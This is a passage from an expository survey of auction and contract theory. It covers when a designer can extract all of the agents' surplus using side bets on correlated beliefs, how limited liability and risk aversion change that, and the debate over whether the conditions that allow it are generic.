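| .1 | 1 | .0324 | .348 | 3.6 | −16.65 |
| .5 | 5 | .25 | .5 | 0 | −156.25 |
| .9 | 9 | .0324 | .652 | −3.6 | −23.85 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | .6 | 0 | 0 |

No type gains more than .25, and a penalty of 6,250 would reduce that limit to .025. The remaining contracts are easier. Type 1 has the highest rent, so it can pay a flat 10. Every type strictly between 0 and 1 is detectable, so a flat charge and one steep bet are enough, as in the shop.

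The order of the two steps matters. The designer first separates type 0 from type 1, ignoring the other types. She then adds a bet that types 0 and 1 consider fair and all other types expect to lose, and makes it large enough to undo any gains that the bet on state 2 gave to the types in between. Only types next to type 0 keep a little rent, which the designer must accept to take all of type 1's rent.

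Lopomo and colleagues prove that this works for any finite number of states. If a type's belief is extreme but not exposed, some bet is fair to a smaller group of types that includes it, and unfavorable to everyone else. The belief is also extreme within that group, so the designer can repeat the step until only that type is left. Each step lowers the dimension of the set of beliefs by at least one, so with n states she needs at most n − 1 bets. She then adds up the bets, starting with the one for the smallest group, and scales each new bet so that the expected losses it imposes on types outside its group outweigh any gains they had from the earlier bets.

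### Rahman's claim of full extraction

With infinitely many states there may be infinitely many dimensions, so Lopomo and colleagues use a different proof, based on *duality*. They look for the lowest number c for which some schedule of side bets costs each type at most c under its own contract and lets no type gain more than c from another type's contract. The solution to the dual problem shows what prevents c from being lower. If c had to stay above zero, the dual solution would contain mixtures of types whose average beliefs match those of single types but whose average rents are higher. Probabilistic independence rules this out by the same averaging argument as before, because the only mixture that reproduces a type's belief is the type itself.

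The idea of using duality comes from Rahman's *Surplus extraction on arbitrary type spaces* (2012). According to Lopomo and colleagues, Rahman argued that an analogue of convex independence gives full, not just virtual, extraction on general type spaces if the designer can offer an infinite menu. In the 2019 version of their paper, they add that Rahman's setting was meant to include McAfee and Reny's as a special case.

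Their counterexample contradicts the claim for that case, and it seems hard to dispute because it needs only three states and, in the numerical version above, a few lines of algebra. The duality proof shows that the designer can bring c arbitrarily close to zero, but full extraction requires a schedule that reaches zero. In the example, the largest gain from type 0's contract is at most 156.25 divided by the penalty, a bound that approaches zero as the penalty grows but never reaches it.

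Detectability does not guarantee full extraction, which fails in the shop even though every buyer there is detectable. Lopomo and colleagues show that a stronger condition is sufficient, namely that each type has a fair bet on which all other types lose at least some fixed amount. This condition always holds for finitely many types with convex independence, but it never holds when beliefs change continuously along an interval of types, because a type's closest neighbors lose almost nothing on its bet.

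### Which contract each type chooses

Virtual extraction limits what each type can gain, but types may still choose contracts meant for others. In the shop's infinite menu, a buyer with value 80 expects to pay 30 under their own contract. The contract for value 78 would cost them 28 plus an expected loss of 1 on the bet, so they choose it instead. Every buyer with a value between 50 and 52 takes the contract for value 50.

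In 2019, Lopomo and colleagues called it an open question whether virtual extraction could also be incentive compatible. The revised paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2022, shows that it can. If virtual extraction is possible, a finite menu achieves it, and each type has a best contract on a finite menu. The designer can therefore assign each type the contract it would choose anyway. The buyer with value 80 would then be assigned the contract written for 78.

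Infinite menus are less reliable because a type may have no best choice. For example, if a menu offers a flat charge of 1 + 1/n for every positive whole number n, every charge has a cheaper alternative. Lopomo and colleagues suspect that, even under probabilistic independence, some infinite menus that achieve virtual extraction are not incentive compatible, but they leave the question open. A designer who only wants money can avoid the problem by using a finite menu. However, a finite menu sorts the types into finitely many groups, so she never learns exactly which type she is facing.

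## The size of the bets, limited wealth and risk aversion

Convex independence can hold even when beliefs differ only slightly across types. In theory, a seller can therefore extract the full surplus from bidders whose values are barely correlated, but she needs enormous bets to do it. We can calculate their size in Myerson's example, where two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100.

### How the bets grow as correlation fades

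Let both values be equally likely, and let q be the probability that the other bidder has the same value. In Myerson's example q = 2/3, and the values are independent when q = 1/2. The seller gives the object to a highest bidder, who pays their reported value. A high type who claims to be low wins with probability (1 − q)/2 and gains 90 from winning, so the expected gain from lying is 45(1 − q).

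To cancel this gain, the seller makes everyone who reports 10 take a bet. The bidder pays x if the rival is high and receives (1 − q)x/q if the rival is low. A low type breaks even, because it thinks the rival is low with probability q. A high type gives this only probability 1 − q and expects to lose (2q − 1)x/q. Setting this loss equal to the gain from lying gives

x = 45q(1 − q)/(2q − 1).

As q falls toward 1/2, the numerator settles near 11.25 and the denominator goes to zero, so the bet grows without limit.

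| q | Low bidder pays if the rival is high | Low bidder receives if the rival is low | Seller's revenue with unlimited bets | Seller's best revenue if no bidder can lose more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 5.06 | .56 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| 2/3 | 30 | 15 | 70 | 70 |
| .6 | 54 | 36 | 73 | 73 |
| .51 | 562 | 540 | 77.05 | 74.95 |
| .501 | 5,625 | 5,603 | 77.46 | 74.99 |
| .5 | no bet works | no bet works | 75 | 75 |

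At q = .51, a bidder who would pay at most 10 for the object has to risk losing 562.

A similar formula applies to Riordan and Sappington's bet, which rewards a type in one state and punishes it equally in all the others. If the type gives the rewarding state probability p and a liar gives it the lower probability p′, the punishment must be at least

(gain from lying) × p/(p − p′).

*On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design* gives this formula for a firm that privately knows its costs. The difference between the two beliefs is always in the denominator.

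In the fourth column of the table, the seller's best revenue approaches 77.5 as q falls toward 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the case of independence, it drops to 75 because she can do no better than turn low bidders away. When q is slightly below 1/2, she can reverse the bet and again earn almost 77.5, so the drop occurs only at that point.

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme (2012), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information*, found the same jump in a different market. A buyer can try one of two keys on a locked box, and the seller knows which key fits. The contents are worth 3 to one type of buyer and 5 to the other, with equal probability. If neither type has any idea which key is right, the seller's information is worth 1.5 to the first type and 2.5 to the second, and she does best by charging 1.5. But suppose the first type thinks that one key is right with probability .50002, and the second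 type thinks the same about the other key. The seller can then take the whole average surplus of 2, by charging about 12,500 if one key turns out to be right and paying out about 12,500 if the other does. (Babaioff and colleagues print payments twice this large, which would charge each type twice what the information is worth.)

They prove that as the prior approaches a limit, the best revenue can jump down at the limit but cannot jump up. This is because a seller can always give up a little revenue to make every type strictly prefer taking part and reporting honestly, and the resulting mechanism still works when the prior changes slightly. With independent bidders, for example, she could ask 99 instead of 100 and earn 74.25, and this price would still work if the values were slightly correlated.

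### Bidders who cannot lose much

Suppose that no bidder can lose more than L, perhaps because they have no more money or because the law limits their liability. The seller can still extract the full surplus as long as x is at most L. If L is 100, q must be at least 5/9.

Below this cut-off, a bet with stake L cancels only a fraction L/x of the high type's gain from lying. The seller's best response is to sell to a pair of low bidders only with probability L/x, which reduces the gain from lying in the same proportion, and otherwise to keep the object. Her revenue is then

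100 − 50q + 5q × L/x.

The first two terms are what she earns by always turning low bidders away, and the last is what the bets add. At q = .51 and L = 100, she sells to low pairs 18% of the time, and the bets add .45 to a revenue of 74.5. As q approaches 1/2, x grows without limit and the last term goes to zero, so revenue approaches 75 and the jump disappears.

This holds in general. If losses cannot exceed L and every bet is fair, gains are also limited, except in very unlikely states. Two types with nearly the same belief then expect nearly the same payment under any permitted contract. A mechanism that works near independence therefore almost works at independence, so it cannot earn much more than the best mechanism there. Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, showed that full extraction fails when bidders have limited liability or are risk averse, because the seller's best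 revenue then changes continuously with the prior. Babaioff and colleagues proved a similar result for sellers of information who may charge the buyer but never pay them, provided every type thinks every state is possible.

Achieving efficiency through correlation also depends on large payments. McAfee and Reny's middleman can complete every worthwhile trade when values are correlated, which no honest plan could do in Myerson's example with independent values. But Kosmopoulou and Williams (1998), in *The robustness of the independent private value model in Bayesian mechanism design*, show that if payments are bounded, efficient mechanisms that satisfy interim participation and balance the budget on average remain impossible when values are slightly dependent. They see this as a justification for the common assumption that values are independent.

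Risk aversion has a similar effect, because even a fair bet hurts someone who dislikes risk. Consider a bidder with wealth of 1,000 whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. For this bidder, Myerson's bet, with stakes of 30 and 15, is as bad as losing .23 for certain, and the bet at q = .51 is as bad as losing 169. A smaller bet would now be enough to deter lying, because liars dislike risk too. But the low bidder would still have to risk about 315, and the seller would have to pay about 70 on average to make the bet acceptable, while the object is worth only 10 to the winner. The seller can still use very small bets, which hardly hurt such a bidder, but they deter very little lying.

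### Contracts with firms that have limited liability

Demougin and Garvie (1991), in *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability*, study a principal who hires an agent with private information and later sees a signal correlated with it. They compare a limit under which the principal can never take money from the agent with one under which the agent's profit can never be negative.

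The first limit is milder because the agent also bears the cost of production. An agent who produces and receives nothing loses that cost, and the principal can use this potential loss to make the agent bet on the signal. If the signal responds strongly enough to the agent's type, the principal can get the ideal outcome and leave the agent no rent. With a weaker signal, the limit binds, production is inefficient and the agent keeps some rent. Under the second limit, the agent can never lose anything, and Demougin and Garvie show that this limit binds however informative the signal is. The signal still reduces the inefficiency, and output and welfare rise as it becomes more informative.

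*On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design* studies which bets work best when losses can be no larger than a limit L. With several signals, Riordan and Sappington's bet keeps the largest loss small by spreading the punishment. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel showed in 2006 that this is the best bet for deterring an agent from slightly misstating its type. It can fail when the bet for a type in the middle has to deter imitators on both sides.

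Suppose a firm's cost is low, medium or high, and the buyer reimburses the reported cost. A low-cost firm that claims a medium cost gains 21, and a high-cost firm that does so loses 9. The medium-cost firm considers three signals equally likely, while the low-cost firm gives them probabilities of .1, .4 and .5, and the high-cost firm .5, .4 and .1. Suppose also that a firm reporting a medium cost must take a bet that pays 2k on the first signal and loses k on the others. The low-cost firm expects to lose .7k on the bet, so k must be at least 30 to deter it from claiming a medium cost. The high-cost firm expects to gain .5k, so k must be at most 18 to deter it, and no value of k deters both.

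A bet with three different payoffs works. Let the medium-cost firm gain 67.5 on the first signal, lose 60 on the second and lose 7.5 on the third, so it expects to break even. The low-cost firm would expect to lose exactly 21 on this bet and the high-cost firm to gain exactly 9, so neither profits from lying. The bet puts the large loss on the second signal because both of the other firms consider that signal more likely than the medium-cost firm does. Adding the two requirements together shows that this loss must be at least 60, so the buyer can extract everything from these firms only if a firm can lose 60.

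The paper concludes that, when there is some slack in the limit, the best bet generally gives a reward for the signal that points most strongly to a high cost, an intermediate payoff for the signal that points most strongly to a low cost, and the largest loss for every signal in between. If the limit is too tight for even this bet, the buyer asks for less efficient amounts of output. For an intermediate range of limits, she distorts output but still leaves the firm no rent.

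### When no bidder may end with a loss

Ex post participation sets L to zero, so no type's payoff can ever be negative. Full extraction would leave each type with an average payoff of zero, so its payoff would have to be zero in every state it considers possible, and its contract could contain no bet. Any type that values the allocation more could then take the same contract and keep the difference, so full extraction fails. In the 10-or-100 example, the seller's best revenue under this constraint is 100 − 50q whenever q is below .9. At q = 2/3, this is 66 2/3, the same revenue that Myerson found when the seller could not pay the bidders.

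The exception is a state that an honest agent considers impossible, because a penalty in that state never affects them. Krähmer's seller relies on such penalties, catching liars when they report a signal that could not have occurred. Albert and colleagues credit Lopomo (2001) with showing that, in general, full extraction is impossible under ex post participation.

A seller can still profit from information that buyers do not have. *The Value of Information Concealment* (Fu, Liaw and colleagues, 2017) compares a seller who conceals a signal about a buyer's value with one who reveals it before the sale. A seller who reveals the signal can do no better than to post the best price for each signal. In the first example, the buyer's value is at least v with probability 1/v, up to some maximum H. Any price from 1 to H earns 1 on average, although the average value is 1 + ln H. With a small probability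 ε, the seller's signal is the buyer's exact value, and otherwise it is blank. A seller who reveals the signal earns at most 1 + ε ln H.

The seller who conceals her signal uses the rare exact signals to reward honesty. When the signal is blank, a buyer who reports v gets the object with probability ln v/ln H and pays exactly v for it, so an honest buyer gains nothing and, without a further reward, would report a lower value. When the signal is exact, the seller keeps the object but pays the buyer if his report matches the signal. The payment is (1 − ε)/ε times the most that the buyer could gain by lying in the blank case. The buyer never loses money, but the payments grow as exact signals become rarer, just as side bets grow when correlation weakens.

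Fu and colleagues prove that this seller earns at least (1 − ε)(ln ln H − 2), so the ratio between the two sellers' revenues has no upper limit as H grows and ε shrinks. But the guaranteed revenue grows extremely slowly. It exceeds 1 only when H is more than about 500 million, and it is always far below the full surplus.

In their second example, the seller never pays the buyer. The signal is a list of coin tosses, one for each of many widely spaced levels of value, and each toss decides which of two neighboring values is possible at that level. The seller gives the object to any buyer whose reported value is possible given the tosses, and charges a third of that value. An honest buyer always gets the object and keeps two thirds of its value. A liar has to guess a coin toss, so they get the object at most half the time and on average keep at most half of its value. The seller collects a third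 of the average value, which can be arbitrarily many times what she would earn by revealing the tosses.

Such large gaps cannot arise if the seller can never pay the buyer and the buyer's value has a *regular* distribution given each signal. Concealing the signal can then at most triple her revenue. Regularity is a standard smoothness condition that often holds for a single category of customers but often fails for a mixture of categories. For a mixture of k regular distributions, concealment can raise revenue by at most a factor of 3k. With several bidders and the same assumptions, a simple auction that uses the other bids to set a price for the highest bidder earns at least a fifth of the best possible revenue.

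Tang, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals*, cite this gap as a reason to study secret signals that may be wrong, such as a language model's guess about a buyer. In their model, the signal is either the buyer's exact value or a random draw from the population. Only the buyer knows which, and the seller does not know how likely each case is. Their best mechanism guarantees at least about 82% of the buyer's value if the signal is accurate, and the same share of the best revenue without a signal if it is random. Charging either the signal or the best ordinary price, chosen by coin toss, guarantees only half in each case.

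Protecting buyers from losses can reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best ordinary price is 1/2 and earns .25 on average. The seller also has a signal of the buyer's value, which is either accurate or random, and the buyer knows which. In one mechanism, the seller sets the price equal to the signal but makes the buyer commit before seeing it. If the signal is accurate, the buyer expects to pay exactly their value and buys. If it is random, the buyer expects to pay 1/2 on average and buys if their value is higher, so the seller again earns .25. But a buyer with value .6 may then have to pay .9.

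In the other mechanism, the seller sets a hidden price equal to the larger of 1/2 and the signal, and the buyer may guess the signal. A correct guess lowers the price to the signal. The buyer sees the price before deciding whether to buy, so the buyer never loses money. If the signal is accurate, the buyer guesses correctly and pays their full value. If it is random, the seller earns about 0.208 instead of 0.25. Tang and colleagues prove that a mechanism of this kind always earns the buyer's full value when the signal is accurate, and at least half of the best ordinary revenue when it is not.

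### Simpler payment rules

Large payments do not fully explain why sellers don't use these auctions. At q = .9, the low bidder in the 10-or-100 example risks only about 5. Crémer told the economist Massimiliano Amarante that the usual explanation, about weak correlation leading to very high payments, is "not good enough". Sellers use first-price auctions even when correlation is high.

Sellers may want simple rules, such as the same payment schedule for every type. Albert and colleagues study how much such a rule costs the seller when there are fewer states than types, which can happen if the seller merges several outcomes of a signal to estimate their probabilities more precisely. Suppose one buyer's value is 2, 4 or 8, with probabilities of .5, .25 and .25, and a signal has two outcomes. The probability of the first outcome is 0, .2 and 1 for the three types, respectively. The full surplus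 is 4.

With a single schedule that always sells, the seller can charge at most 8 after the first outcome and 2 after the second, for an average of 3.8. A menu extracts everything:

- The buyer with value 2 pays 12 after the first outcome and 2 after the second.
- The buyer with value 4 pays 8 after the first outcome and 3 after the second.
- The buyer with value 8 pays 8 either way.

The gap grows with the number of types, n. Albert and colleagues show that, in a family of examples like this one, the menu can earn (n + 1)/4 times as much as the best mechanism in which honesty is optimal after every outcome. These results assume interim participation, so the menu can use large charges in unlikely states. The charge of 12 in the example is harmless because the buyer with value 2 never pays it.

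Amarante (2002), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, examines a different restriction, in which payments depend only on the bids. In Crémer and McLean's mechanism, by contrast, each bidder chooses a lottery as well as making a bid, and the lottery's payments can depend on the rivals' bids and on the lotteries they choose. Myerson's side bets depend only on rivals' reports, but in his example a bidder's reported value reveals everything the bidder knows. In general, a type also includes beliefs about others, and two bidders with the same value can hold different beliefs.

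The states are then the rivals' values instead of their full types. Amarante shows that convex independence must hold for the bidders' beliefs about those values. Suppose each of two bidders has a value of 10 or 100 and also a private clue about the other bidder, which gives four equally likely types:

| Type | Belief about the rival's type: 10 with clue A, 10 with clue B, 100 with clue A, 100 with clue B | Probability that the rival's value is 10 | Rent in a second-price auction |
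|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with clue A | .55, .25, .15, .05 | .8 | 0 |
| 10 with clue B | .25, .35, .25, .15 | .6 | 0 |
| 100 with clue A | .15, .25, .35, .25 | .4 | 36 |
| 100 with clue B | .05, .15, .25, .55 | .2 | 18 |

The four beliefs about the rival's full type are linearly independent, so a seller who asks for the clues can extract the full surplus with one fee schedule. If payments depend only on bids, only the third column matters. In that column, the second type's belief is halfway between those of the first and third types. Its rent is zero while theirs average 18, so by the averaging argument the seller cannot extract the full surplus.

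Amarante concludes that there are open sets of auctions in which no such rule achieves full extraction, so small changes to the prior would not restore it. The paper's stronger claim, that extraction requires exactly one type for each value, is wrong when there are three or more values. Its proof assumes that if there are more types than values, one type's belief is always a mixture of the others, but four beliefs about three values can be the corners of a parallelogram, and then none of them is a mixture of the other three.

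## Whether convex independence is the typical case

Limits on what people can lose explain why a poor or cautious bidder might keep some rent, but not why others would. If convex independence nearly always holds, bidders who have money and don't mind risk should earn nothing from their private information, and sellers should offer strange side bets wherever values are correlated, but neither seems to happen.

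Nishimura collects several responses to this puzzle. McAfee and Reny wrote in 1992 that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Crémer and McLean themselves thought that economic intuition and informal evidence suggested their result was "counterfactual", although they added that "we know of no way to test such a proposition". Börgers advises readers of his 2015 textbook to treat it as "a paradox rather than a guidance to the construction of mechanisms".

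### Finitely many types

The puzzle depends on convex independence being typical, and nobody disputes that it is when the number of types is fixed and finite. With three types and three states, for example, the beliefs are three points in a triangle, and convex independence fails only if they lie on one line. Three points chosen at random line up with probability zero, because a line has no area. A tiny change to one of the points can also end a violation, while a small enough change cannot create one.

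The same reasoning works for any number of types if there are at least as many states. Linear dependence then requires certain determinants to equal zero, and the set of beliefs that satisfy such equations has zero volume. Lopomo and colleagues describe convex independence in this case as *generic*, a term with several meanings that agree here: it holds for almost all beliefs.

Auctions usually have enough states, and every extra bidder adds more. With three bidders and five values, each bidder has five types and faces 25 states.

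With more types than states, convex independence is no longer typical. For example, if four beliefs over three states are drawn uniformly at random from the triangle of possible beliefs, the probability that one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the other three is one third.

### Two values and one belief

This counting assumes that each value comes with its own belief. In Crémer and McLean's model, a bidder's belief comes from conditioning the prior on the bidder's value, so different values nearly always produce different beliefs. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, objects that an outsider is normally unsure about both what the bidder would pay and what the bidder believes, whereas in Crémer and McLean's model, knowing the value is enough to know the belief.

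Suppose that a tenth of the high-value bidders in Myerson's correlated example lose interest in the object and value it at 10. Losing interest gives them no information about the rival, so they keep the high type's belief. Neeman calls such a type LH because it has a low value and the high type's belief, alongside the ordinary types L and H.

Because H and LH share a belief, no bet can separate them. If LH wins the object with probability q, it will pay at most 10q on average. H can claim to be LH and win the object, which it values at 100, on the same terms, so the seller must leave H a rent of at least 90q. She can eliminate this rent only by never selling to LH.

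An efficient auction has to sell to LH at least when both bidders are LH. An LH bidder thinks the rival is LH with probability 2/3 × 1/10 = 1/15. If a coin toss decides between them, the LH bidder's chance of winning, q, is 1/30, so H's rent is at least 3. The two bidders' rents together cost the seller 2.7 on average. She earns more by keeping the object whenever both bidders are LH, which happens once in 300 auctions and wastes 10 each time. Full extraction fails, but she still earns 66.67 out of a possible 66.70.

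Neeman's own example is a public good, such as a park, which two agents each value at 0 or 1. They must cover its cost, which is between 2/3 and 1. If their types are independent, no voluntary scheme always provides the good when it should, because each agent hopes the other will pay. With the same correlation as in Myerson's auction, side bets solve the problem. When some agents are LH, the bets still make everyone reveal their belief at no cost, but an agent's belief no longer determines their value. If only one agent has H's belief, that agent can pay the whole cost and decide alone, and the choice is efficient. If both have it, each again hopes the other will pay.

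The general reason, as Neeman proves, is that agents' values are independent once everyone's beliefs are known. If an agent's value were still evidence about someone else, two types with the same belief would have to hold different beliefs about that person, which is a contradiction. So a designer can use correlation only to the extent that beliefs reveal values. Beyond that, she faces the usual tradeoff between rent extraction and efficiency.

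With many agents, the loss can be total. Neeman assumes that the cost grows at least in proportion to the number of agents, n, and that an agent with any given belief has at least some fixed probability of valuing the good at zero. The probability that any voluntary scheme provides the good then falls to zero as n grows, even if the good is worth far more than it costs. In a large group, most agents' reports hardly affect the decision. Such an agent can keep the same reported belief but claim a value of zero, pay nothing on average, and almost certainly get the same outcome. Neeman's upper bound on the probability shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many agents, although the true decline may be faster.

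Neeman defends types like LH by noting that economists and decision theorists have traditionally treated preferences and beliefs as independent, presumably because different mental processes produce them. Neeman also reports a construction by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris that adds such types to any model. Each type keeps its belief but, with a small probability, draws a new value at random. Beliefs then no longer determine preferences, however small that probability is.

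### Mixing priors

That construction shows that there are models that prevent full extraction arbitrarily close to every model that permits it, but not which kind is typical. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argue in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that models that prevent full extraction are typical.

Their argument starts with two priors. Nature tosses a biased coin to decide which one applies, and the bidders learn the result but the seller does not. Suppose that Myerson's correlated prior applies with probability 99% and that the two bidders' values are independent with probability 1%. Each bidder now has four types, with these joint probabilities:

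| | 10, correlated | 100, correlated | 10, independent | 100, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10, correlated** | .33 | .165 | 0 | 0 |
| **100, correlated** | .165 | .33 | 0 | 0 |
| **10, independent** | 0 | 0 | .0025 | .0025 |
| **100, independent** | 0 | 0 | .0025 | .0025 |

In the independent case, bidders with values of 10 and 100 still share a belief, so full extraction fails for the mixture as a whole. Whatever the weights, any mixture that contains a prior under which beliefs do not determine preferences has the same problem. Heifetz and Neeman also prove the harder converse, that if beliefs determine preferences under both priors, they do so under every mixture of the two.

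Together these facts mean that the priors under which beliefs determine preferences form what geometers call a *face*. The side of a cube is an example, since the midpoint between two points of the cube lies on a given side only if both points do. A side has no volume. Volume has no direct counterpart in infinitely many dimensions, so Heifetz and Neeman use a substitute called *shyness* and show that the face is negligible in that sense. The face, or any shifted copy of it, meets a line drawn from a prior inside the face to a blocking prior outside it in at most one point, and so covers none of the line's length. Since full extraction requires beliefs to determine preferences, the priors that permit it are negligible too.

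The argument needs a convex family of priors, one that contains every mixture of its members. Heifetz and Neeman consider this assumption natural, because a seller who might hold either of two priors might also be unsure which is right. Crémer and McLean's family has a fixed number of types and is not convex, because mixing two models with two types per bidder produces a model with four. Averaging the two probability tables entry by entry would keep two types per bidder, but it would describe bidders who never learn which model was drawn. The two theorems therefore do not contradict each other.

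The theorem also doesn't show how much surplus the seller loses. In the example above, she can earn 75 out of 77.5 when the values are independent and the full surplus when they are correlated, so she averages 70.05 out of a possible 70.075. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that the set of priors from which a designer can extract all but a small fixed share of the surplus is not negligible, and that its complement isn't either. If so, their notion of "almost all" doesn't settle whether a seller can get nearly all the surplus.

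### Small changes in beliefs

Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, argued without using mixtures that full extraction is generically impossible when the number of types is not fixed. Lopomo and colleagues cite Barelli for the opposite conclusion. Chen and Xiong (2011), in *The genericity of beliefs-determine-preferences models revisited*, found difficulties in Barelli's approach. Using an amended definition, they proved that models in which beliefs determine preferences are generic in a topological sense, which concerns small changes rather than volume.

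Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, then did the same for extraction itself, using priors on the universal type space. The proof has three steps:

1. Every prior has neighbors, as close as one likes, with finitely many types, distinct values and full rank. A seller can extract everything under such a neighbor.
2. Take the mechanism for one of these neighbors, extend its payments continuously to all other types, and lower every payment slightly.
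3. Under any prior close enough to that neighbor, nearly all types still gain a little by taking part. The few that would lose stay out, and because they are rare, the seller loses little.

For an *open and dense* set of priors, a seller can take at least 99% of the surplus. Dense means that every prior has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and open means that a small enough change to a member keeps it in the set. The same holds for 99.9%, 99.99% and so on, with a possibly different set each time. Priors that belong to all of these sets let the seller get as close to the full surplus as she likes, and topologists count these priors as almost all priors.

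Suppose that in the 1% case of the mixture above, the rival has the same value with probability .501 instead of .5. This barely changes the prior, but low and high bidders now have different beliefs about the rival, so the seller can take the whole surplus. She still needs enormous bets to do so because the correlation is so weak.

Heifetz and Neeman had conjectured that a mechanism built for one prior could do much worse under another prior arbitrarily close to it. For example, a seller who charges exactly 100 loses the sale to a bidder whose value is 99.99. The small discount in Chen and Xiong's second step prevents this.

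### Why the two notions disagree

A simpler question shows how "almost all" can give opposite answers. The question is whether a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 gives positive probability to exactly 1/2.

Mixing can add a lump but never remove one. Combine any distribution with one that always yields 1/2, and the result has a lump. The distributions without a lump are therefore a face, and Heifetz and Neeman's notion makes them negligible. But spreading a lump evenly between .499 and .501 removes it while hardly changing the distribution. In the other direction, a small enough change cannot give a distribution without a lump one of size .01, or of any other fixed size. Topologically, then, almost all distributions have no lump. (Heifetz and Neeman use the same example but class the distributions with a lump as topologically large. Their formula for this set mistakenly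 includes distributions that put probability all around the point and none on it.)

Mixing a little of another model into the original can create a pair of values that share exactly the same belief, but it can never remove such a pair. A small change in beliefs is enough to remove it.

The answer also depends on which changes count as small. Chen and Xiong treat two priors as close if one turns into the other by moving most of the probability only a short way, to types with similar values and beliefs. Under another standard measure, *total variation*, priors are close only if they give nearly the same probability to every event, so moving a lump from .5 to .5001 is as large a change as moving it to 1. Gizatulina and Hellwig adapt an example of Chen and Xiong's to show that with total variation between priors, the topological answer reverses and agrees with Heifetz and Neeman's. This is because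 adding the independent case in the 1% mixture changes any prior by at most 1%, and every prior close enough to the result must still contain that case. However, Chen and Xiong's *Supplement to "Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction"* shows that their result survives a stricter measure than their own, under which the sets of types possible under the two priors must also be close.

These notions rest on different ideas of where priors come from. For Heifetz and Neeman, a prior represents the seller's doubt about which model is right, and a slight suspicion that values are independent is enough to block full extraction. The topological results treat each type's belief as something that could have been slightly different, so two identical beliefs are a coincidence. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information*, an abstract by Gizatulina and Hellwig, supports this idea by deriving beliefs from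 all the information people have. That information includes a person's own value, so if the value is even slight evidence about anyone else, two people who differ only in their values cannot share a belief.

Neeman's LH type requires that a bidder's value be no evidence at all about the other bidders. This is a very exact requirement, though economists impose it whenever they assume independent values. If the seller can make bets of any size, whether she extracts the full surplus can depend on whether values are faint evidence or none. When bidders can lose only a limited amount, the surplus she can extract no longer jumps at independence, and the dispute about genericity loses most of its practical importance.

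### Types that fill a continuum

Gizatulina and Hellwig (2014) study types described by finitely many numbers and show that, in a topological sense, almost all belief functions make beliefs determine preferences. When types lie along a line, their beliefs trace a curve, and two types share a belief where the curve meets itself. In a plane, a curve that crosses itself still does so after a small change, but in three dimensions a small change can separate the two parts. Beliefs about four states have three dimensions, so two types share a belief only by accident. In general, the result requires beliefs to have more than twice as many dimensions as types do.

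Convex independence is harder to satisfy. The curve of beliefs can wind around one of its own points, so that the point lies well inside the convex hull of the rest and stays there after any small change to the curve. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) show that such curves exist in any finite number of dimensions. With a continuum of types and finitely many states, the condition is therefore not typical even in the topological sense. With infinitely many states, this cannot happen, and they prove that almost all continuous belief functions satisfy McAfee and Reny's condition, the version of convex independence for infinitely many types.

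The main step in their proof shows how to repair any belief function with small changes. They cover the types with finitely many small, overlapping groups and choose a belief for each group that is close to its members' own. They choose these group beliefs to be linearly independent, which is always possible when there are infinitely many states. Each type then receives a weighted average of the beliefs of its groups, so its belief moves only slightly. If a mixture of types has the same average belief as type t, then by linear independence every type in the mixture must share a group with t. Because the groups are small, these types are all close to t, and repeating the argument with ever smaller groups leaves only t itself.

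This result limits the rent of every type, whereas Chen and Xiong's limits the average and relies on excluding the types that don't fit. Chen and Xiong's argument therefore does not apply to a public good such as an open park, from which nobody can be excluded. Gizatulina and Hellwig's results suggest that, with correlated values, a designer can typically come as close as she likes to providing such a good efficiently. Under Neeman's assumptions, the probability of providing it falls to zero as the group grows. The predictions differ because Neeman assumes that someone with any given belief might value the good at zero, while in almost all of Gizatulina and Hellwig's models a person's belief determines their value exactly.

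Gizatulina and Hellwig also object to Heifetz and Neeman's convex families. They argue that if each model's types fill whole regions of a space, a family closed under combination contains at most countably many models, and that almost all such families contain no blocking prior. This argument is less convincing against the largest family, all priors on the universal type space, because it includes every blocking prior. Gizatulina and Hellwig accept that a designer cannot extract the full surplus from the universal type space as a whole, where every belief occurs together with every value. They show instead that almost all of its compact subsets allow virtual extraction.

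They nevertheless agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in the real world. They attribute this to the designer's limited knowledge rather than to a failure of convex independence. She would have to know precisely how each participant's beliefs depend on their type, which they think is quite unlikely.

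## Designers who do not know beliefs exactly

The economist Robert Wilson criticized applied game theory for relying on *common knowledge*, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Designers drew from this criticism the rule that an auction should depend as little as possible on the details of the distribution of values, because a seller may find those details expensive or impossible to learn. Fu and colleagues call this rule "Wilson's principle" and trace it to a 1987 essay.

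Side bets depend heavily on the seller knowing the bidders' beliefs. Albert, Conitzer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations* that a seller who gets these beliefs wrong can lose both participation and honest bidding. By contrast, a seller who sets a reserve price for the wrong distribution earns somewhat less, but bidders still take part and bid honestly.

### What a small error does

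In the three-type example, the designer wrote type A's contract, (−10, 15, 15), for the belief (.6, .2, .2). If A gives the first state probability p, the contract costs A 15 − 25p on average. This is zero at p = .6 but .5 at p = .58, and A has no rent to cover the difference, so A refuses. The designer can also be wrong about type C, who was assumed to give the first state probability .2. At that belief, A's contract costs C 10 on average, so C is just willing to pay its own flat price of 10. If C's probability is .22 instead, A's contract costs it only 9.5, and C takes that contract.

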